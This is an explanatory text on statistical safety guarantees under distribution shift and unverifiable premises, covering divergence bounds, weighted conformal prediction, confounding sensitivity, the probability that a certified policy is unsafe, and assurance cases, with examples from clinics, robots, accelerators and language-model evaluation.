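A bound that covers every kind of shift is loose for any particular one. In the clinic where the candidate harms 2% of younger patients and 40% of those over 75, the expected bound was 0.085, so the breakdown point is 0.065, which allows the share of over-75s to rise from 10% to 16.5%. Shifty, which assumes that nothing changes within each age group, could allow a share of nearly 20% with the same data.

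### Limits on ratios

The f-divergences are a different family of distances, based on the ratio of each case's probability in deployment to its probability in the test data. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to this ratio and averages the results over the test distribution. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation, while f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives a version of the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large ratios much more heavily.

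If the chi-squared divergence is at most ρ and the risk in the test population is r, the risk in deployment is at most

r + √(2ρ × r × (1 − r))

The permitted increase now shrinks to zero as r does, because this divergence limits how much more common the harmful cases can become. Suppose the clinic's share of over-75s rises from 10% to 20%, which raises the true risk from 0.058 to 0.096. A user with unlimited data who knew only that the chi-squared divergence is 0.056 would get a bound of 0.136, below the ceiling of 0.15. If the user knew only that the total variation distance is 0.10, the bound would be 0.158 and the user would have to refuse.

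The tighter bound requires a stronger assumption. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if deployment contains anything that the test distribution never produces, so a finite ρ rules out, for example, a new group of patients or a new side effect. A total variation limit of ε allows them in up to a share ε of cases.

### Conformal thresholds without exchangeability

Conformal methods assume exchangeability, which fails whenever conditions drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, replaced this assumption with a bound on how much its failure can cost. Their method gives each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. It then sets the threshold from the weighted errors, so that cases from conditions like today's count for more. If the usual method would cover the true answer with probability 1 − α, the probability falls short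 of this by at most

Σᵢ wᵢ × dᵢ ÷ (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If swapping made no difference, the new case would be no more likely to have an extreme error than a past case picked at random according to the weights. The sum adds up how much each swap can weaken the guarantee when it does make a difference. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also uses the fact that computing an error score from each case can't increase these distances. Only changes that affect the errors matter, so a drift in features that the prediction model ignores doesn't weaken the guarantee.

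For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between case i's distribution and the new one's. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases and that distance grows by 0.001 with each step back in time. With equal weights, a method that aims for 90% coverage could lose up to 67 percentage points of coverage. If each case instead gets 95% of the weight of the case after it, the loss is at most 3.8 points. The threshold then depends mainly on the last few dozen cases, which usually makes the prediction intervals wider. Setting all the weights to zero reduces the bound to zero, but the interval then contains every possible answer.

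On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted ones stayed close to it. If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless when it is very large, and that choosing good weights takes some prior knowledge of how the data are likely to drift. They think qualitative knowledge, such as knowing that the drift is gradual, is usually enough. That may be enough to choose weights, but stating a guaranteed level of coverage requires the distances themselves.

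In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) assume a limit on the distribution shift and raise the threshold until coverage holds for every distribution within that limit. When the shift is measured in total variation, the method subtracts the limit from the target miss rate. To keep the miss rate at or below 20% after a shift of up to 0.05, it calibrates for a miss rate of 15%.

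### Two tests on robots

Subtraction has an obvious breaking point, which Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, work out for systems that predict robot failures. If the permitted shift ε is as large as the permitted miss rate δ, the only valid threshold is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Below that point, the number of calibration runs must be at least

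(1 − δ + ε) ÷ (δ − ε)

With δ at 0.2, the method needs 4 runs when there is no shift, 17 when ε is 0.142 and 99 when ε is 0.19. A user who wants a miss rate of 5% can't allow for a total variation distance of 0.05 or more, however much data there is. The chi-squared version has no such cutoff. For the clinic's divergence of 0.056, calibrating for a miss rate of about 1.3% keeps the rate in deployment below 5%.

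Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on forecasts of a simulated F-16's altitude, where the random noise was slightly larger in deployment than in calibration. They aimed for bounds that held 80% of the time and set ε, the limit on the shift, at 0.142. In the most direct version of the method, only the bounds that allowed for the shift reached 80%. More cautious versions also reached 80% without allowing for it, so meeting the target doesn't show that the limit was right.

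In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a box past an inspector without moving too fast. In deployment, the range of the box's starting positions moved by one centimetre in each of two directions, which is a total variation distance of about 0.10. Zhao and colleagues estimated the resulting change in the error scores at 0.051 for one version of the method and at most 0.076 for the others. These estimates came from 800 runs in deployment conditions, and an operator who had those runs could calibrate on them directly instead of relying on a limit. Zhao and colleagues use the estimate only to validate their algorithms and suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice.

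Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, studied changes in how a robot fails. Their warning system learns from past failures which states are dangerous and should miss at most a chosen share of future failures. They trained it on 25 simulated crashes of a small drone, with a target miss rate of 5%, and then changed how often the drone started on each side of a room with pillars. When the training data included crashes from both sides, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the new mix of starting sides. When the data included none from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as crashes there became more common.

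Feldman and colleagues apply the bound of Barber and colleagues and call it fairly tight for the missing side, but it is far too pessimistic for the other cases. When the share of crashes on one side went from 25% to 100%, the distance could be as large as 0.75, and the bound allowed a miss rate of 95%. All the training crashes come from one distribution, so only the new crash has changed, and a sharper bound limits the rise in the miss rate to the distance itself. That bound is still of little use here because it allows a miss rate of 80%. The size of a shift is thus a poor guide to its harm, since a large change in the mix of known failures had almost no effect while a failure missing from the data had a large one.

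### The limit is also a premise

An obvious objection is that the user, who could not verify that ε was zero, also can't verify that it is at most 0.042, because the log can look the same either way. A second limit, on how wrong the first may be, would have to be verified too, and so would any limit added after it. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing a suitable limit "a longstanding problem".

The objection applies to nearly every premise, though the data are sometimes of partial help:

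| Premise | What the user limits instead | What the data can reveal about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment has the same population | Distance between the populations, or the range of group shares | New patients' recorded traits give a minimum distance, but unrecorded traits may differ more |
| Each action keeps its average cost | Change per month or episode | Past changes give a minimum, but the next one may be larger |
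| The propensities are right | Relative error in each probability | Average weights can give a minimum |
| The data cover the candidate's actions | How fast outcomes can change between similar patients | Logged outcomes can show that the limit is too low, but only where there are data |
| No hidden factor drove both actions and outcomes | The factor's effect on the odds of treatment (Γ) | The log gives no minimum, though a randomised trial may |
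| Nobody tampered with the records | Number of corrupted records | Known forgeries give a minimum |

Each row's guarantee needs a limit that is high enough, but the data can at best show that a limit is too low. The exceptions are quantities the tester controls, such as the number of times an analyst used the test data.

A limit still requires judgement, as the objection says, but it is an improvement on the exact premise. Two real populations are almost never identical, so the original premise, ε = 0, is almost certainly false. The claim that ε is at most 0.042 may well be true, and a doctor who knows the patients can dispute it with reasons.

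### Ways to choose a limit

One approach, used by Cauchois and colleagues, is to assume that future data could differ from present data about as much as parts of the present data differ from each other. Their algorithm looks for a direction in the recorded features along which the model's errors grow. It then raises the threshold until coverage holds in every slice of the data along that direction with at least a minimum share of the cases. This threshold corresponds to a value of ρ, so it also protects against other shifts of that size. They describe the method as well motivated but heuristic, and the user still has to choose the minimum share.

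An analyst can do something similar for confounding by treating a recorded factor as if it were hidden. Suppose half the patients are over 75, and the doctor gives B to 30% of younger patients and 10% of older ones. The overall rate is 20%, or odds of 0.25. Learning that a patient is in the younger group multiplies those odds by 1.7, and learning that the patient is in the older group divides them by 2.25, so a hidden factor as influential as age would need a Γ of 2.25. This benchmark can be too low, because a hidden factor may influence the doctor's choice more than any recorded one. In the earlier example of the doctor who never gave B to severely ill patients, the test would have released the unsafe candidate with 200,000 cases even at a Γ of 5.

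Past shifts can also help set the allowance. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks. Published models lost between 3% and 15% of their accuracy on one and more than 11% on the other. An allowance of zero is therefore hard to defend even when people try to reproduce the same conditions.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) compares a worst-case estimate with an actual shift, using a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. The model relies partly on laboratory tests, and hospitals differ in how often doctors order them. Among 10,000 patients at one hospital, the method finds the subset of a given size on which the model does worst, while keeping the mix of demographics and disease the same. Smaller subsets represent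 larger hypothetical shifts, so varying the size produces a curve of worst-case accuracy.

Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at a second hospital. The rate in the worst-case subset reached 23% when the subset contained 39% of the cases. The model's accuracy at the second hospital roughly matched the worst-case estimate for that subset. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network with similar patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that records from an emergency department cannot show how the model would do in intensive care.

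Sometimes people can use the same curve to make a decision without assuming a limit on the size of the shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the model with qSOFA, a simple warning score in common use, on the subsets where the model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate at every size of shift they examined. A hospital choosing between the two would not need to know how large the shift will be, as long as it is of this kind.

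A third option is to publish the breakdown point and let readers judge whether a larger failure is plausible. Statistics alone can't settle that question, and different hospitals can reach different conclusions from the same report. This option works best when the breakdown point is in units that readers understand. A doctor can consider whether more than 4.2% of cases might turn out differently, or whether B's harm rate might rise from 3% to 10%, but the equivalent chi-squared limit of about 0.009 would mean little to most doctors. A breakdown point is not a probability, so a high one, like a high design sensitivity, is reassuring only to readers who have reason to rule out larger failures.

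### Credibility against informativeness

Stronger assumptions support stronger conclusions but make those conclusions less credible. The economist Charles Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) cites Manski for the trade-off and shows a way to measure it.

Ek and colleagues' method bounds the loss of one new person under a candidate policy, rather than the average loss. For each probability 1 − α, it computes an upper limit on that person's loss that holds with at least that probability. Plotting the limits for all values of α gives a limit curve, which shows rare severe outcomes that an average can hide. The user supplies a value Γ that limits the error in the propensities, whether the error comes from confounding or a bad model. The guarantee holds for any sample size if the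 true error is within Γ. As Γ increases, the curve moves towards larger losses. They define informativeness as the highest probability at which the limit is still below the largest possible loss.

In simulations where the true Γ was 2, the curve for an assumed Γ of 1 was invalid. The curves for 2 and 3 were valid, though the one for 3 was quite conservative, even with four times as much data. The effect of a larger assumed Γ on informativeness also depended on the past policy that produced the data. Informativeness stayed around 90% at every Γ for two of the three policies tested, but fell to just above 60% at a Γ of 3 for the third, which rarely took some of the relevant actions.

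Ek and colleagues also applied the method to blood mercury in 1,107 Americans, comparing people who ate more than 12 servings of fish or shellfish a month with people who ate at most one. For women on the high-fish diet, the average level was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well under the guideline of 8 for women of child-bearing age. The limit curves were less reassuring:

| Diet | Women certified to stay below 8 µg/L, Γ = 1 | Γ = 3 |
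|---|---|---|
| More than 12 servings a month | About 80% | About 50% |
| At most 1 serving a month | About 95% | About 95% |

These percentages are lower bounds on the share of women below the guideline. The conclusion about the low-fish diet hardly depends on Γ, so someone who distrusts the propensities can accept it almost as readily as someone who trusts them. The certificate for the high-fish diet depends heavily on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

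Ek and colleagues recommend reporting curves for several values of Γ, up to the largest at which the curve is still informative. This shows the trade-off, but the range ends where the method stops being useful, and the true Γ may be larger. A reader who sees only the informative curves could mistake the range for a judgement about which values are plausible.

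## What a guarantee is worth when a premise cannot be checked

Delta limits unsafe releases as a share of all runs, including those that end in "No Solution Found". The share of released policies that are unsafe can therefore be higher than delta, even if every premise holds, so a hospital whose safety test has just released a policy can't treat delta as a limit on the probability that this policy is unsafe.

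### Most released policies can be unsafe

Suppose 90% of the candidates that reach the test are unsafe. The test passes 5% of those, as delta allows, and 20% of the safe ones, which often fail for lack of data. Out of 1,000 candidates, 45 of the 900 unsafe ones and 20 of the 100 safe ones pass, so 45 of the 65 released policies, or 69%, are unsafe. The guarantee still holds because the algorithm released an unsafe policy in only 4.5% of runs.

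| Unsafe share of candidates | Unsafe share of released policies if 20% of safe ones pass | If 90% of safe ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 69% | 33% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |

The answer depends on how good the candidates are and on how often the test passes safe ones, and the guarantee covers neither. All that follows from the guarantee is

Pr(unsafe, given release) ≤ δ ÷ Pr(release)

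If an algorithm with delta set to 5% releases a policy in only one run in twenty, the right-hand side is 1, so every policy it releases could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

These figures are the worst the guarantee permits. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality usually does far better. In the doctor's example with 2,000 cases, it would pass a candidate just above the ceiling less than once in a million runs. A t-test passes such candidates at a rate much closer to the permitted 5%, so the table is a realistic warning for the more common tests, which need less data.

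In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured the effect in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from recorded behaviour. Their method selects recorded robot runs to imitate. It scores each run for safety, labels a random 200 as safe or unsafe, and uses the labels to certify, with delta set to 10%, that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. If it can't, it issues no certificate. They repeated the certification step with 6,000 random calibration samples for each task.

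| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a false certificate | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | Under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The rate of false certificates stayed below 10% for every task and sample size, as the theorem requires. PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 had almost the same rate, but a certificate is fairly trustworthy for PointGoal1 and worthless for PointGoal2. In PointGoal2, more than a quarter of every selection the method could make was unsafe, so all 283 certificates it issued were false.

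Haroon and Fleming suggest reporting an estimate of the certification rate alongside each certificate, together with the bound δ ÷ Pr(certify). Both can be calculated from labels the user already has. The true share of false certificates was within the bound in all 24 combinations of task and training run where at least a tenth of samples led to a certificate. The bound mostly failed where certificates were rarer, because the method then overestimated the certification rate. A more obvious approach, estimating the chance of error from the same 200 labels, did much worse, giving 4% on average when the true figure was 43%. A certificate appears when the sample happens to look cleaner than the pool, so an error estimate from that same sample is too low.

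### When the premises are in doubt

The guarantee is a conditional statement. If one of its premises is false, the statement is still true, but nothing about the candidate policy follows from it. The policy may still be safe, or it may be unsafe, like the one the algorithm released almost every time in the earlier example where the doctor kept treatment B from severely ill patients.

To get from the conditional statement to a probability the hospital can act on, someone has to put a number on the premises. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to do this for estimates of catastrophic risk. Write X for the bad event and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

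P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X on the assumption A that the assessment has no flaw. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

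For the safety test, let X be the release of an unsafe candidate. If the hospital is 90% confident in the premises, the failure rate is 5% when they hold and 50% when they don't, the total is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

or 9.5%, nearly twice what the user asked for. If 90% of candidates are unsafe and the test still passes 20% of safe ones, the unsafe share of released policies rises from 69% to 81%.

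Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In a safety test, the theory is probability theory, which few people doubt. The premises are part of the model. Calculation errors deserve more attention than they usually get, since the program that computes the bound can have a bug. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which about 1% to 2% of drug administrations had a dose error. They also cite a bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language that went unnoticed for nine years. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

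Confidence that all the premises hold also falls as their number grows. The test on logged data with Hoeffding's inequality has nine premises. If they were independent, 98% confidence in each would give only 83% confidence in all of them, and 90% confidence in all of them would require 98.8% in each. Premises are seldom independent, but the probability that at least one is false is always at least the largest of their individual probabilities of being false and at most the sum of those probabilities.

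Going through the premises separately shows where the failures come from. Here is one way a hospital could arrive at 9.5%, with invented figures and assuming that at most one premise fails:

| What is wrong | Chance of this | Chance of releasing an unsafe candidate | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 5% | 4.5 |
| A hidden factor drove both actions and outcomes | 5% | 70% | 3.5 |
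| The patients in deployment are different | 4% | 25% | 1.0 |
| The propensities are wrong | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |

Lowering delta to 1% would cut the total to 5.9%, but keeping the same margin would take about 54% more data. Lowering it further would help little, because the other rows add up to 5 points whatever delta is. Randomising the treatments while recording the log would remove the hidden factor and bring the total to about 6.3% with delta left at 5%. A user with figures like these should probably do both before collecting the extra data needed for a delta of 0.1%.

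One objection is that a false premise could just as well make the test safer. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. That reply is weaker for a safety test with delta at 5%. Some false premises do make the test too cautious, as when the log understates how often the doctor gave a harmful treatment. The 50% therefore has to be an average over harmless and harmful errors, and a user who knows that the likely errors make the test too cautious can defend a much lower figure.

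### Very low ceilings

For a ceiling of 15% harm, doubts of this size are uncomfortable but bearable. They are decisive when the ceiling is very low. Suppose people accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a machine seriously injures someone. A 1% doubt about the premises, with a 10% chance of injury if they fail, contributes

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

This is ten times the ceiling, even if the machine is perfectly safe when the premises hold. To meet the ceiling only by being more confident in the premises, the user would have to be 99.9% sure of them.

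The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, shows how hard such confidence is to justify. An influential analysis put the chance of the accelerator producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far above the analysis's bound on the risk. The argument was in fact flawed because it relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, so the flaw had hidden no danger, but nobody knew that during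 those five years.

Testing reaches a limit at about the same point. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines the sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test language models. It calculates that a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would pass a 313-prompt test, with no harmful replies, 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest test the paper reviews. By the same formula, supporting a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a harmful reply.

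The calculation leaves out the chance that a premise is false. With the 1% doubt and 10% chance of harm above, that chance adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, which equals the bound that 3,000 clean prompts support. Using 30,000 prompts would make the test ten times as expensive without reducing the risk from the premises, which would then be most of the total. Aviation has the same problem in an extreme form. Certification standards call for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about 340,000 years of flight without a failure, so manufacturers must rely on arguments about the design.

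### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The 9.5% total combines two kinds of probability. Delta is a frequency, while the 90% is a degree of belief about a single fact, that this hospital's log has no hidden factor. No one can count failures across a population of similar hospitals, a tenth of them with a hidden factor, because no such population exists. A strict frequentist would be right to object that the total is not the frequency of anything, and that two careful people can get different totals from the same log.

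The hospital still has to release the policy or keep the old one, and either choice amounts to a judgement about the premises. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that the two kinds of probability differ only in degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Probabilities in risk management are often rough, disputed and based on experts' judgement, but people who have to choose have nothing better. Someone who accepts the premises can also reasonably adopt the 5% as their own degree of belief before the test runs, so that every term in the sum is a degree of belief.

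The numbers in the table above also need evidence behind them. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post about arguments over existential risk, criticises writers who assign a sizeable probability to an implausible claim without much new evidence, and calls the results "manufactured probabilities". The same criticism would apply to the table if a hospital made up its figures and then reported 9.5% to one decimal place.

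The formula is more useful for working out how small the doubt would have to be than for estimating it. The user can then ask whether anyone can defend a figure that low. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the chance of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say they have very little idea of the true figure, and conclude that someone would need to argue that it is that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to law, where a judge may have to assess a risk estimate when the main uncertainty is whether the estimate is sound.

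If a user of the doctor's test can tolerate a 10% chance of releasing an unsafe candidate, and expects a 50% failure rate if a premise is false, they can accept up to an 11% chance that a premise is false. A colleague who knows how the doctor chooses treatments can dispute that figure. A range also reflects the uncertainty better than a single total. If confidence in the premises is between 70% and 99%, and the failure rate if a premise is false is between 10% and 100%, the total chance of releasing an unsafe candidate is between 5% and 34%.

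### Open assumptions and unearned certainty

Defenders of conditional guarantees can point out that every decision to release a policy depends on assumptions, and that most procedures leave them unstated. A committee that approves a dosing rule because it did well on last year's records also assumes that next year's patients will be similar and that nothing important is missing from the records. Anyone who proves a theorem has to state these assumptions. Critics can then attack the premises, researchers can repair them, and auditors can check some of them. Chance patterns in a small log also often mislead people, and the test behind the guarantee limits that error with a known amount of data.

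The case against such a guarantee is that people may misread the number or rely on it too much. A headline has room for "95% confidence that harm stays below 15%" but not for the nine premises behind it. A reader who knows no statistics may take 95% for the chance that the policy is safe, which is wrong even if every premise holds. When NeurIPS accepted the paper by Ozisik and Thomas on attacks against safety tests, the meta-reviewer suggested telling casual readers that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace a particular field's safety requirements. The diabetes treatment in the paper's experiments, for example, would still need medical oversight. The word "guarantee" can also lead people to drop other precautions. A hospital that stopped following up patients because the policy had a certificate would be making them less safe.

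Which of these effects is larger depends on who receives the number. It helps a statistician who also gets the premises and has the authority to refuse the policy, but a hospital manager who gets only the 95% figure may well be worse off.

### Assurance cases

Safety engineers have long worked with evidence that is valid only under certain conditions, and they rarely rely on a single test. They usually present this evidence in an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. An assurance case has a main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. Regulators in several industries encourage assurance cases as support for certification.

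*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, lists what the main claim should specify, including the system version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. For the doctor's candidate, the claim might read: "This version of the policy, used for adults at this clinic, harms no more than 15% of patients." The safety test would support one narrower claim, that the low harm rate in the log is not due to luck. The other claims would need separate evidence, and any gap would show up as an unsupported claim. A replay of the logged decisions could support the claim about propensities, and an interview with the doctor could address hidden reasons for choosing a treatment.

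Some premises can be stated as operating conditions for users to follow. If the certificate depends on the share of patients over 75 staying below 15%, the clinic can count them and return to the old policy if the share reaches that limit. It can't monitor a hidden confounder this way, because the confounder isn't measured.

### Independent lines of argument

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. Ord and colleagues praise an analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments this way. According to the analysis, any such black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would be a threat only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which they probably couldn't do. If they were both stable and neutral,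 they would still grow too slowly to matter, as the survival of dense stars under natural bombardment shows.

Engineers call this a multi-legged argument, and its weakness is that the legs may not be independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes in its review of the field that evidence can be diverse without being independent. Suppose each of the two arguments has a 10% chance of failing, and they are independent except for a shared premise that has a 5% chance of being false and would make both fail. The chance that both fail is then 5.3%, over five times the figure for fully independent arguments. Two estimates from the same hospital log have this problem, however different their formulas, because a hidden factor in the log would bias both. A small randomised trial is a much better second leg for the doctor's candidate because it doesn't share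 the assumption about hidden factors, though it could share the one about future patients.

Physical and procedural safeguards can limit the harm when a premise is false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "barrier argument", in which several independent safeguards stand between a fault and the harm, such as human reviewers who take over if an automatic filter fails. A barrier lowers the chance of harm when the premises are false, P(X | not A), but not the chance that they are false, P(not A). In the earlier example of the machine with a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, a barrier that stopped nine in ten of the injuries caused by false premises would reduce their contribution from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, equal to the ceiling. But the barrier would have to work when the premises are false, and reviewers who learned to recognize danger from the same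 records as the filter may miss the same cases.

### Ceilings on the total risk

Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. As a guide, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable except in exceptional circumstances. A yearly risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

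These limits apply to the risk people actually face, which is P(X) in the formula of Ord and colleagues. A designer who compares P(X | A) with the limit ignores the chance that the premises are false. One remedy is to divide the permitted risk in advance, as an algorithm divides delta among several bounds, and reserve a share for false premises. For a machine that endangers the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000, so reserving half would allow a risk of 1 in 20,000 from false premises. If a false premise would mean a 10% chance of death, the probability of a false premise could then be at most 1 in 2,000. Few hospital logs could support that much confidence, so in practice the designer would need to add barriers or leave the machine switched off.

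### The scope of recent certificates

Several certificates published in late 2026 include careful statements of what they cover. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the error rate of judges, language models that check whether another model's replies are safe. Their bound combines the judge's errors on its training examples with a penalty for the amount of information needed to describe the fine-tuning. On the largest of four data sets, the certified error rates of the most compact judges were between 17% and 23%. Each certificate applies to one generator, the model that writes the replies, with fixed weights, sampling settings and system prompt, and to a fixed mix of user prompts. Any change that alters the mix of prompts and replies requires a new certificate, and the work does not cover distribution shift.

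This is exact but demanding. Developers often revise system prompts, and in experiments by Salem and colleagues, a new template alone nearly tripled a model's error rate. A company can check three of the four conditions by looking at its own settings, but it doesn't control the fourth, an unchanged mix of user prompts.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) addresses the case where developers try many settings on the same test questions and report the best. Li and Long say an audit report must at least include every setting the developer might have chosen, the rule for when to stop testing, the program that extracts answers from the model's text, and delta, the allowed probability that the certificate fails. They also keep the raw replies, because a later change to the extraction program could otherwise change what the certificate covers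 without anyone noticing. In tests on mathematics questions, ordinary error bars for the best-looking setting fell below the error rate on fresh questions in up to 22.5% of random splits, against a stated rate of 5%. The certificate's bound never fell below that error rate, but it was looser. In one case it was 10.9% when the error rate on held-out questions was 3.9%. Li and Long still assume that the questions are independent draws from one unchanging source.

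Other recent papers address these misreadings. *SafeRestore* (2026), on software that restores industrial images, calls its result "a repeated-sampling statement, not a posterior probability" that a given image is safe. It also warns that a user who certifies five policies separately at a delta of 10%, then picks any that passed, has a guarantee at only 50% confidence. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) certifies changes that an AI system proposes to the formal rules governing a system's behaviour. Its certificate covers the average success rate during certification, and extends to the period after the new rules take effect only if the user also assumes that conditions persist. *Organising Trajectory Evidence* does not allow evidence from one deployment to be transferred to another.

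Scope statements like these identify which conditions matter, but not how likely they are to last. They can also show that a certificate covers something other than what the user cares about. Haroon and Fleming's certificate applies to the recorded runs that a robot learns from, and they stress that it doesn't bound the cost of the resulting policy. In a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, within the 25% limit, but the robot that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. To certify the policies themselves, they ran each one 2,000 more times in simulation and bounded its average cost directly. Ten of the fifteen tasks passed. Outside a simulator, those 2,000 runs would have exposed people to a policy not yet shown to be safe.
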